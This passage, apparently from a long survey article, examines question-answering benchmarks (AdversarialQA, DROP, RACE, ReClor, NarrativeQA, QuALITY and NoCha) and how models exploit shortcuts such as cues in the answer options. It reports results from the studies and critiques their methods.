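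Much of that difference may come from the datasets. AddSent keeps SQuAD's questions and reference answers, but Miller and colleagues point out that people score about 10 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD. No model could be expected to keep a score of 90 on a dataset where people disagree that often about the answer. Gupta and colleagues' standard for robustness doesn't account for this, so it can't distinguish a model that reads news badly from one that scores as high as the dataset allows.

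Mistral-7B fits the pattern that Awadalla and colleagues found. Its scores on SQuAD and on other datasets were similar but low, with F1 always below 85. Gupta and colleagues did not test models with hundreds of billions of parameters or the commercial models of 2023, so their results cover only models that a university could fine-tune at the time.

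## AdversarialQA and questions written to defeat a model

Yang and colleagues used a model to filter HotpotQA's questions after crowdworkers had written them. Adversarial collection instead tests each question on a model while the writer is still working, and keeps only the questions the model gets wrong. This should exclude questions that the model can answer by matching words, but it also makes the dataset depend on which model the writers faced.

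### DROP and Quoref

Two datasets from 2019 used the method to collect one particular kind of question. For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. They chose Wikipedia passages full of numbers, many of them summaries of American football games. Crowdworkers wrote questions with BiDAF running in the background and could submit only those it got wrong. In one example, a painting with a high estimate of $12 million sold for $16.3 million, and the question asks how many dollars above the estimate that was. BiDAF answered "$16.3 million" instead of 4,300,000.

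DROP has 96,567 questions. The best existing system that Dua and colleagues tested scored 32.7 F1, compared with 96.4 for experts. A new model that could also count, add and subtract scored 47.0. BiDAF fails partly because it can only return words from the passage, so it can't answer questions that require calculation, however simply they are worded.

*Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) contains more than 24,000 questions that require working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. The workers who wrote the questions used a strong model to help them avoid wording that gave the answer away. The best model scored an F1 of 70.5, compared with 93.4 for people. Some shortcuts remained, however. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that high scores on Quoref don't necessarily show coreference reasoning, and that the best Quoref models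 did considerably worse on a new sample of questions with fewer biases.

### Three models in turn

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, let writers ask anything about a passage, as SQuAD had. Their dataset is now known as AdversarialQA. Collection works like this:

1. The writer reads a passage, types a question and highlights the answer.
2. The model answers the same question.
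3. A program calculates the F1 between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the writer tries again.
4. If the writer wins, the question goes into the dataset.

The threshold prevents writers from winning when the model's answer differs only slightly from theirs. If the writer highlights "New York" and the model returns "New York City", F1 is 0.8 and the model wins.

Bartolo and colleagues ran the process three times, once each against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD. Each round produced 10,000 training questions, 1,000 development questions and 1,000 test questions. Three other people then tried to answer every development and test question, and a question stayed in the dataset only if at least one of them gave a matching answer.

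| | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that beat the model | – | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Questions that passed the human check | – | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 on the test questions | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Longest phrase shared by question and passage (average words) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Average answer length (words) | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

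Stronger models were harder to beat, and people also scored lower on the questions that beat them. The human scores compare one randomly chosen checker's answer per question with the writer's answer alone, so they are not comparable with the usual human F1 on SQuAD, which allows several reference answers. The fall from 78.5 to 73.7 could reflect harder reading, more ambiguous questions, or longer answers, whose boundaries are easier to disagree about. The training questions did not go through the check, so if they resemble the others, between 12% and 17% of them would have failed it.

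### How the questions changed

Most of the drop in wording shared between question and paragraph came with BiDAF, the weakest model. The longest shared phrase fell from 3.0 words in SQuAD to 2.2 in questions written against BiDAF and 2.0 in those written against RoBERTa. The models may not explain the whole drop, because workers also had instructions on the writing page to avoid words from the paragraph. SQuAD's workers received similar advice, but they got no feedback from a model when they ignored it.

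Bartolo and colleagues also classified 100 questions from each dataset by what a reader needs to answer them. In SQuAD, 57% of the questions had an answer stated in almost the same words as the question, compared with 8% of those written against BiDAF. The adversarial questions relied more on paraphrase, and those written against stronger models more often required outside knowledge or facts from several places. Fewer of the adversarial questions had dates, names or numbers as answers, probably because the models were already good at finding a span of the right type.

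Each set also reflects the weaknesses of the model it was written to beat. Comparisons made up 11% of the questions against BiDAF, but only 1% of those against BERT and 3% against RoBERTa. BiDAF was much worse at comparisons than the other two, so comparison questions were an easy way to beat it.

### The same model, trained again

A model's training depends partly on chance, including its random starting values and the order of its examples. To measure how much this mattered, Bartolo and colleagues trained ten new copies of each model on the same SQuAD questions. The collection procedure guarantees that the original models have an exact match of zero on the questions that defeated them. The new copies averaged 11.6% for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa.

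Some of the questions had therefore exploited chance features of one training run. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that question writers should try to defeat an ensemble instead of a single model. But the copies still failed on more than 80% of the questions, so most of the difficulty was not specific to one copy.

### Learning from the hard questions

The next table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on 10,000 questions of each kind. All four training sets used the same passages. The DROP and Natural Questions columns cover only questions in SQuAD's format.

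| Trained on | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Questions against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Questions against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Questions against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training on any of the adversarial sets improved results on all three, and on DROP. After training on the questions written against BiDAF, RoBERTa scored 39.9 on the questions that had defeated RoBERTa, close to the 41.0 it scored after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. A set collected with a weak model can therefore still help train a stronger one. BiDAF, however, learned almost nothing from the questions that had defeated it. After training on them, it scored 11.6 on new questions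 of the same kind, below the 15.7 it scored after training on SQuAD.

RoBERTa's SQuAD score, in the first column, falls as the model that the question writers faced gets stronger. This drop disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all of SQuAD plus the three adversarial sets. It then scored 86.9 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone, and its score on the questions written to defeat RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 52.7.

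### A randomized comparison

Different people wrote SQuAD's questions several years earlier, so this comparison mixes the effect of the method with other differences between the writers. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed those differences by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three worked from the same passages, wrote five questions on each and received the same base pay. The first two groups also earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model, which could double their pay.

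Kaushik and colleagues made two training sets from the BERT group's questions, one of questions that had fooled the model and one of questions picked at random, whether or not they had fooled it. They made a third set from the third group's ordinary questions, matched so that all three sets had the same number of questions on each passage, about 11,300 in total. They then trained models on each set and tested them on AdversarialQA and twelve datasets from the MRQA shared task. The table gives F1 for RoBERTa; the averages in the last row are calculated from the individual scores.

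| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, against BiDAF | 61.9 | 63.4 | 55.0 |
| AdversarialQA, against BERT | 42.5 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| AdversarialQA, against RoBERTa | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| DROP | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| Natural Questions | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
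| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| SearchQA | 21.5 | 23.6 | 33.0 |
| Average of the twelve MRQA datasets | 51.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

Training on adversarial questions prepared RoBERTa better for other adversarial questions, including DROP's, and worse for most other questions. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested RoBERTa on DROP, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and its results follow much the same pattern in each study. Kaushik and colleagues found the largest losses on datasets such as NewsQA and SearchQA, which Bartolo and colleagues did not test.

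The middle column is usually better than the first, so keeping only the successful questions made the training data worse. One likely reason is that this skewed the questions' topics. In the development set, 148 of the ordinary writers' questions began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 among an equal number of questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so workers who wanted the bonus had a reason to ask about something else.

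Mixing in 23,100 existing questions narrowed the average gap between the last two columns across the twelve datasets from 1.9 points to 1.1. Adversarial questions therefore do less harm when they supplement a training set than when they make up all of it, but Kaushik and colleagues found no clear general benefit from using them instead of the same number of ordinary questions.

### A test made of one model's mistakes

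Questions that are useful for training don't necessarily make a fair test. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agree that the standard benchmarks had become too easy for models, but argue that collecting questions models get wrong is the wrong remedy, mainly because a model can score better on such a test just by being different from the one used to collect the questions, whether or not it is better.

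Suppose models A and B each fail on a fifth of ordinary questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up only of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although they are equally good, because the test leaves out the questions that B fails and A answers correctly. The retrained copies show a milder form of this effect, since a new BERT scored 18.9 points higher on exact match than the old one without being any better.

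Bowman and Dahl also object that the method can remove from the test skills that the model already has. If BERT is good at dates, a test collected against BERT will contain few questions about them, and a new model that is bad at dates will lose few points.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested whether AdversarialQA is unfair to the models its questions were written to defeat. They trained a range of models on SQuAD and found that the adversarial questions were harder for all of them, with signs that they were especially hard for the model the question writers had faced. They call this evidence limited because they could check only BERT and RoBERTa in this way. Bartolo and colleagues' scores for models trained on all of SQuAD show the same tendency.

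| Model | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |

RoBERTa scores 7.6 points higher than BERT on the questions written to defeat BERT, but 2.2 points lower on those written to defeat RoBERTa. If only one of these sets is used to compare the two models, the choice of set determines which model appears better.

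Phang and colleagues had more data on automatic filtering, which uses a model to remove the easy examples from an existing dataset. They filtered four datasets of sentence pairs and multiple-choice questions with each of 18 models. A model nearly always fell in the ranking when it was tested on examples it had been used to select. In the two datasets where they could check, human annotators had also disagreed more often on the examples that remained. They advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model used to build it.

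Bartolo and colleagues recommend adversarial collection mainly for datasets on which models already exceed the human score. Most ordinary questions in those datasets no longer distinguish between models, so it makes sense to concentrate on what models still get wrong. Collecting enough ordinary questions to detect small improvements would be expensive. Bowman and Dahl calculate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million, whereas AdversarialQA cost about $27,000.

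Bowman and Dahl do see a use for adversarial writing in competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid questions that defeat each system. The writers' success rates of 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% are roughly this kind of measurement. They rank the three models in the expected order, and because they include failed attempts, no model is scored as if it got every question wrong.

### How long an adversarial set stays hard

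The AdversarialQA questions written to defeat BiDAF were already close to obsolete when the dataset was released. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on them, compared with 78.5 for people.

*Dynabench* (2021) proposes to keep replacing the questions, and introduced an open-source web platform where people write them against current models over several rounds. In *Dynaboard*, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) added a service that runs submitted models itself, so that comparisons don't depend on scores reported by the models' developers. *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for setting up new tasks. New rounds can keep a test difficult, but each round still consists of questions that its model got wrong, so the objection about fairness remains.

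Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, devised a score, AdvScore, to tell when a set has stopped being adversarial. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when skill equals difficulty. The margin μ is the probability for a skilled person minus the probability for a skilled model, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. The score of a question is then

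AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

The bonus κ runs from 0 to 1 and grows with γ. The penalty δ measures disagreement among the most skilled people, which often means a question is ambiguous. A negative score means the question is easier for models than for people.

Sung and colleagues applied this to four sets of trivia and fact-checking questions, using 9,347 human responses and ten models released up to 2024. TrickMe, a set of trivia questions written to defeat a model, was the most adversarial of the four against 2020 models, but its score fell sharply, to 0.13 in 2024. FM2, which tests fact-checking, and Bamboogle, a set of two-step general knowledge questions, have had negative scores since 2022. Sung and colleagues attribute Bamboogle's negative scores to its reliance on a single device, as in asking for the capital of the second-largest US state by area.

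The paper's own set, AdvQA, had the highest score in 2024, at 0.31, and the smallest decline. Expert trivia writers wrote its questions and an editor removed the flawed ones, which may partly explain these results. But the set has only 182 questions, and they were written in 2023, years after TrickMe's, so it had less time to become outdated.

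## RACE, ReClor and clues in the answer options

AdversarialQA's writers had to supply only a question and an answer, but the writer of a multiple-choice question must also invent wrong options, usually three. If the wrong options are poor, a system can find the correct one by comparing the options, without using the passage.

### Two datasets from real exams

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Teachers wrote the questions and four options for each, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The options need not appear in the passage, so a question can ask for the best title or the author's attitude. Crowdworkers classified 500 of the questions and found that 15.8% needed only word matching, compared with 39.8% in a similar analysis of SQuAD. The best model of 2017 scored 44.1%, and the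 crowdworkers scored 73.3%.

Crowdworkers find it hard to write questions about logic, so Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) took the 6,138 questions in *ReClor* from the GMAT and LSAT, the admission tests for American business and law schools, and from practice exams. Each passage is an argument of about 74 words. In one, drivers who always use daytime headlights where they are optional have fewer collisions, yet making headlights compulsory does not reduce collisions. The correct option explains this by saying that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law doesn't require them. The original questions had five options, and Yu and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each at random.

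### How options give the answer away

A correct option has to be defensible, so its writer may add qualifications that make it longer and more cautious. In ReClor's training questions, correct options average 23.06 in length, compared with 21.82 for wrong ones. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* that always choosing the longest option gives the right answer to 29% of RACE questions and about 35% of those in MCTest, a set of children's stories.

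Single words can also be cues. "Motive" occurs 23 times in ReClor's training options, and about 65% of those occurrences are in correct options, compared with an expected 25%. Yu and colleagues picked the most lopsided words from a large vocabulary, so some of these patterns are probably due to chance.

Word overlap with the passage is a weak cue. In *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a rule that chooses the option whose words best match the passage. It was right on 25.6% of 800 questions adapted from RACE, about the same as guessing. Lai and colleagues tested a rule that combines the question with each option and compares the result with each stretch of the passage. It did somewhat better, at 32.2%.

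Other cues come from the meaning of the options. Lai and colleagues print a passage with five questions, one of which can be solved without it. It asks what effect the high cost of postage had. In paraphrase, the options are:

- A. Nobody wrote to anyone.
- B. Lovers lost nearly all contact.
- C. People did all they could to get out of paying.
- D. Recipients would not pay for letters that arrived.

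Option A is too extreme, because a high price rarely stops everyone. Option B is nearly as extreme and, unlike the others, concerns only lovers. Option D is plausible, but people who refuse to pay are also trying to avoid paying, so if D were correct, C would be too. Only one option can be correct, so D must be wrong, which leaves C, the right answer.

The same method fails on another question about the passage, which asks why a girl handed a letter back to the mailman. She had already read her fiancé's news from signs on the envelope, but in the passage she says she had no money for the postage. The option that gives this excuse is wrong, yet it is both the most plausible and the closest to the passage's wording.

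### Scores without the passage

The table gives the accuracy of the large version of RoBERTa, trained and tested on each kind of input. The RACE scores come from *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020), and the ReClor scores come from Yu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Full input | Question and options | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 82.9 | 47.1 | 40.0 |
| ReClor | 55.6 | 45.8 | 43.2 |

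On ReClor, RoBERTa's accuracy was only 12.4 points higher with the passage, question and options than with the options alone. Adding just the question to the options helped little, probably because the exams repeat the same wording, such as which option would most strengthen the argument. RoBERTa relied much more on the passage in RACE, but it still answered nearly half of the questions correctly without it.

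These scores change how we should interpret other experiments on RACE. Si and colleagues trained BERT on altered versions of RACE, but tested it each time on the unaltered questions and passages.

| BERT's training data | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 64.7 |
| Passage words in random order | 63.2 | 56.6 |
| No passages | 48.1 | 51.5 |
| No passages or questions | 41.9 | 45.3 |

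Si and colleagues conclude that BERT does not need correct word order to solve the task. But the right baseline for a model trained on scrambled passages is a model trained without passages, not random guessing. Over that baseline, scrambled passages added 15 points on the middle school exams and 5 on the high school ones. Ordinary passages added 27 and 13, so word order accounted for about half of the benefit on the middle school exams and more than half on the high school ones.

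In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary RACE questions and altered only the test passages.

| Test passage | Accuracy on RACE |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.8 |
| Sentences in random order | 66.8 |
| Function words (such as "the" and "of") removed | 62.0 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 59.7 |
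| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 52.1 |
| All words shuffled | 51.7 |
| Content words removed | 43.2 |

The 43.2% in the last row can't reflect much reading, since the passage had no content words left. It is close to the scores in the earlier tables for models that used only the question and options. The result from reordering sentences is stronger evidence about RACE. BERT kept 97% of its original score, so few of the questions it could answer depended on the order in which the passage presents events or arguments.

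Sugawara and colleagues also checked 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly with the original passage. With all the passage words shuffled, BERT still got 75% of them right, while human annotators could find grounds for an answer in only 30%. For a question about what we can learn about a teacher, Chris Ulmer, BERT correctly chose that he praises his students one by one, though the annotators found no grounds for an answer in the shuffled passage. The sample is small, and including only questions that BERT had already answered correctly favours BERT.

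Si and colleagues also combined the question with its wrong options, shuffled the words and appended the result to the passage as a distractor. BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 41.0% on the middle school exams and from 64.7% to 34.5% on the high school ones. When they instead replaced every wrong option with a scrambled sentence from the passage, BERT scored 48.3% and 43.3% on the same exams. It therefore chose nonsense over the correct answer more than half of the time, apparently because the nonsense contained words from the passage. They assumed that people would reject the nonsense but did not test this. BERT was also not trained on scrambled options, so the unfamiliar text may have caused some of its errors.

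### ReClor's EASY and HARD questions

Yu and colleagues used options-only models to divide ReClor's 1,000 test questions. They trained five models (GPT, GPT-2, and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) on the options alone, four times each with different random starting values. A question went into the EASY set if at least one model got it right in all four runs. If C(m, s) is the set of questions that model m answers correctly in run s, then

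EASY = ⋃ₘ ⋂ₛ C(m, s)

This put 440 questions in EASY and left 560 in HARD. Yu and colleagues required four correct runs to exclude lucky guesses, since the chance of guessing right four times in a row is 0.25⁴, or 0.39%. That calculation assumes the runs guess independently, but they all learned from the same training questions. If every run had learned to choose the longest option, and length was unrelated to the correct answer, all four would still be right on the same quarter of the questions, and those would go into EASY. The set therefore probably contains many more lucky guesses than Yu and colleagues allowed for. But it can't consist only of luck, because the five models averaged about 42% to 43% on the whole test, above the 25% expected from guessing.

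| | Whole test | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, options only | 43.2 | 69.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT | 45.4 | 73.0 | 23.8 |
| BERT-large | 49.8 | 72.0 | 32.3 |
| XLNet-large | 56.0 | 75.7 | 40.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.6 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on RACE first | 65.1 | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| Graduate students | 63.0 | 57.1 | 67.2 |

Even with the full input, GPT did no better than chance on HARD, so nearly all of its advantage over guessing came from questions that a model could answer from the options alone. Its overall score of 45.4% was therefore very poor evidence of logical reasoning.

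Yu and colleagues go further and conclude that the models of the time had difficulty understanding and reasoning in general, with scores on HARD close to random guessing. GPT's score was close to random, but XLNet-large and RoBERTa-large reached about 40%. HARD also excludes questions where a model's shortcuts give the right answer and keeps those where they give a wrong one. A model that combines some reasoning with shortcuts will therefore score lower on HARD than it would by reasoning alone.

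Limited training also explains part of the weakness on HARD. Training RoBERTa on RACE before ReClor raised its score by 14.3 points on HARD but only 3.4 on EASY. ReClor's own training set has just 4,638 questions, and a model could probably answer many of them from the options alone, without learning anything harder.

The students' scores are the best evidence that the HARD questions were not defective. But ten students answered ten questions each, so their higher score on HARD than on EASY could easily be chance.

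### Giving every wrong option a job

Berzak and colleagues tried to prevent such cues when the questions were written. Their method, STARC, gives each answer option a fixed relation to the passage. The question writer marks a critical span, which contains the information needed for the answer, and a separate span that one of the wrong options is based on.

| Option | Relation to the passage | Example |
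|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | Follows from the critical span, usually in other words | Regulating international policy on drugs |
| B | Misunderstands the critical span | Discussing whether indigenous Bolivians may chew coca leaves |
| C | Draws on the other marked span | Discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution |
| D | Plausible, but has no support in the passage | Negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers |

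Under the guidelines, options should also be similar in length, and their wording should be either all alike or all different. If one option does stand out, it should be the correct one no more often than any other.

Berzak and colleagues used this method to write OneStopQA, a set of 486 questions on paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles, each written at three levels of difficulty. RoBERTa scored 86.0% with the full input and 37.2% without the passage, about ten points below its score without the passage on RACE. When they removed only the critical span, it scored 41.1%, so the rest of the paragraph helped little. When they kept only the critical span of the passage, it scored 87.3%.

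OneStopQA is more vulnerable than RACE to models that answer without seeing the question. RoBERTa got 68.8% on OneStopQA this way, compared with 60.8% on RACE. Berzak and colleagues attribute this to OneStopQA's rule that the passage must state or directly imply the correct option. A model can often pick the option that is true according to the passage without knowing the question.

Berzak and colleagues also found that many RACE questions were faulty. Three people independently agreed that 18.3% of a sample had no single correct answer, compared with 3.4% for OneStopQA. Lai and colleagues had estimated that only 5.5% of RACE questions were invalid. Berzak and colleagues estimate that the highest meaningful score on RACE is about 88.8%, which leaves little room for improvement over RoBERTa's 82.9%.

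### Hard passages and hard questions

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) expected difficult passages to produce difficult questions. They had crowdworkers write 4,340 multiple-choice questions on passages from seven sources, including ReClor, RACE and MCTest, and collected half of the questions adversarially. They defined difficulty as human accuracy minus the average accuracy of eight encoder models.

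On questions with a clear answer, this gap was 21.1 points for MCTest's children's stories and 14.8 for ReClor's arguments. Difficulty had almost no correlation with passage length (r = 0.01) or a standard measure of readability (r = −0.08). Questions that needed arithmetic, logic, or an understanding of place or time were more often hard. A gap can't detect passages that are equally difficult for people and models. Still, the results suggest that ReClor is hard for models because of what its questions ask, and that copying its style of passage is not enough to produce hard questions.

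These writers had passed a screening test, and their instructions included bad examples, which were questions that could be answered without the passage. DeBERTa, an encoder model trained on RACE, scored 32.8% on their questions when given only the options, well below RoBERTa's 40.0% on RACE. When also given the question, DeBERTa scored 43.6%, not far below RoBERTa's 47.1%. The models differ, but the results suggest that careful writing removes clues within the options more easily than it stops a system from using the question and options to judge which answer is likely.

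### Knowledge, inference or habit

Raina, Liusie and Gales of Cambridge examined that kind of judgment in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*. They trained one ELECTRA model with passages and another without them, both on RACE++, which adds college exams to RACE. They tested both models on three other datasets without further training.

| Dataset | With passage | Without passage | Random guessing |
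|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 86.8 | 59.1 | 25.0 |
| CosmosQA (everyday common sense) | 73.2 | 52.8 | 25.0 |
| DREAM (dialogues) | 86.0 | 46.1 | 33.3 |
| ReClor | 48.8 | 38.0 | 25.0 |

They also gave partial passages to the model that had been trained with passages. Its accuracy on the three sets of written texts rose roughly linearly as it received more of each passage, so the useful information was not concentrated at the beginning.

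Raina and colleagues attribute the passage-free scores to world knowledge. In one of their examples, the question is about a charity and the answer, "sick children", is obvious. But a model given the question and options can use both knowledge and cues in the options, and its score doesn't separate the two. Removing the question helps separate them a little, because a model can't apply knowledge about charities if nothing in its input indicates that the question is about one. On RACE, this lowered RoBERTa's score only from 47.1% to 40.0%. The remaining 40.0% may still include some knowledge, since an option can be absurd whatever the question is.

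The ReClor result is evidence that the clues in answer options are not all specific to one dataset. A model trained only on Chinese school exams scored 13 points above chance on questions from American admission tests without seeing the passages. The model may have learned to recognize a sensible answer, or the two groups of exam writers may share habits, such as making the correct option longer.

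A comparison with people suggests otherwise. When Berzak and colleagues asked people to guess without the passage, the participants were right on about 39% of RACE questions. They and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on 18% of the questions, close to the 18.5% expected if their successes were unrelated (the product of their accuracy rates, 0.471 × 0.393). If RoBERTa had relied on knowledge that makes an answer obvious to everyone, the overlap should have been larger. Berzak and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned statistical regularities that people can't easily spot.

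Choosing C over D in the postage question because D implies C is sound reasoning, and it works on any exam with one correct answer per question. It bypasses the passage, but a model that does it has shown a useful ability, whereas a model that chooses an option because it contains "motive" has learned only a pattern in one dataset.

Prompted large language models have had less opportunity to learn such habits, so when they score well without the passage, they are more likely than BERT was to be using inference or knowledge. They could also be relying on memory, because both RACE and ReClor contain questions that were already on public websites.

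ReClor is still used to test current models. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes it in a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning before answering, and gives them the passage, question and four options. A single accuracy score on this input doesn't show how much the passage contributed. The EASY and HARD labels cover only the test questions, whose answers are hidden, and they reflect cues that five models from 2018 and 2019 could find. Giving the current model the same questions with and without their passages is a more direct check.

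## Long texts meant to be read whole

Most of the passages described so far fit on a page or two. From 2017, researchers also built tests on magazine articles, screenplays and novels, expecting that a system would have to follow the whole text to answer. But if one sentence holds the answer and a search can find it, the length of the text makes little difference. A system can then use the lookup shortcut, which is to find a short piece of text that matches the question and answer from that piece alone.

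*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) includes a question about how Oscar is related to Dana in the screenplay of *Ghostbusters II*. In one scene, a man makes faces at a baby called Oscar and tells Dana that she has a good-looking kid. A system that searches for the two names and reads only the lines where they appear can answer that Oscar is her son.

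The same method fails on a claim about a mystery novel from *One Thousand and One Pairs* by Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024). The claim says that none of the writers on a train joined an excursion to a gorge, because they had to stay for a festival event. The language model Claude 3 Opus judged the claim true, citing a passage in which chairs are set out for the festival guests while the other passengers go sailing. The claim is false because Juliet, who went on the excursion, is also a writer. To notice this, a reader has to connect the excursion with what the novel reveals about her.

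### NarrativeQA and questions written from summaries

Kočiský and colleagues collected 1,567 stories, half of them books and half screenplays, averaging about 60,000 tokens. Crowdworkers wrote 46,765 questions and answers from Wikipedia plot summaries, without seeing the stories. They had to imagine that they were testing students who had read the story but not the summary. Lookup and word matching should both be harder on these questions, because one sentence of a summary may cover events from many scenes and its wording seldom matches the story's.

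The table gives Rouge-L scores, which measure shared wording. In the full-story test, a search program first picked out 200-word pieces, because the networks of 2017 could not process a whole book.

| System | Given the summary | Given the full story |
|---|---|---|
| People | 57.0 | not tested |
| Span-selecting network, similar to BiDAF | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Attention network | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Network given only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |

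The best network given the full story did barely better than one given no story. This is only weak evidence that the questions require reading a whole book, because the search program may have picked the wrong parts of the story. The human score doesn't show whether they do either, because it comes from people who had read the summary.

After examining three of the films, Kočiský and colleagues judged that most questions require at least several paragraphs. Their example of evidence spread across a story is a question about which injury kills Jacob in *Jacob's Ladder*. An attacker stabs him with a bayonet early on, but only the end of the screenplay reveals that he dies of the wound. A system that found the stabbing could guess that it was fatal without reaching the end, much as HotpotQA models picked the only animal in the supplied paragraphs. *TVShowGuess* (2022) argues more broadly that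 because the questions come from plot summaries, the story must contain explicit evidence for the answers, which leaves little need for reasoning.

Later scores on NarrativeQA can also mislead, because some tests use only the summaries. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a widely used comparison of language models, uses the summaries, so its NarrativeQA score measures how well a model reads about 650 tokens, roughly a hundredth of the length of the story.

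### QuALITY and the 40-second limit

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, who read each text in full before writing questions about it. The 381 texts are mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles, and average about 5,000 tokens. Two groups of people then tried each multiple-choice question:

1. Five people read the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to choose.
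2. Three or five others read the whole text and answered without a time limit.

Questions that most of the first group got wrong went into the HARD subset, and their writers received a bonus. HARD contains 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. The table gives accuracy on the test questions, where random guessing gets 25%.

| | All questions | HARD |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 93.5 | 89.1 |
| DeBERTa with 300 words of excerpts | 55.4 | 46.1 |
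| DeBERTa with no text | 43.3 | 38.2 |

DeBERTa could not process a whole article, so a search program selected sentences that resembled the question. These excerpts raised its accuracy by only 12 points. When Pang and colleagues instead searched with the correct answer, the best model reached 78.3% on the development questions, still about 15 points below people. They conclude that the questions require reasoning over the whole article, but the gap could also mean that the model misread the excerpts or that the search missed a short passage that would have been enough. The 78.3% is probably too high an estimate of the accuracy possible with good excerpts, because searching with the correct answer favors sentences that make that option look right.

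The time limit measures how hard an answer is for a person to find. Someone reading at an ordinary speed gets through perhaps 150 to 200 words in 40 seconds, whereas a large language model can process the whole article at once. The untimed readers also rated how much of the text each question needed. They chose a third of the text or more in 26.1% of ratings for HARD questions and 21.7% for the others. A few paragraphs were therefore usually enough even for HARD questions, although agreement among raters was poor.

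*L-Eval* (2023) reuses 202 of QuALITY's questions and also reports that extracted paragraphs were enough to answer most of the dataset. It adds new questions about the whole text, such as how many words a story contains and who speaks the longest dialogue. Answering these requires going through the entire story, but a simple program can count words without understanding them.

### NoCha and pairs of claims

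Karpinska and colleagues asked 23 people to write pairs of claims about novels they had already read. Each pair has one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character. An example on the NoCha website, from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*, is about whether a character called Nusis can work out which kind of portal a "reagents key" opens. The claim that she can't is true, because the object is really a cure for poisoning.

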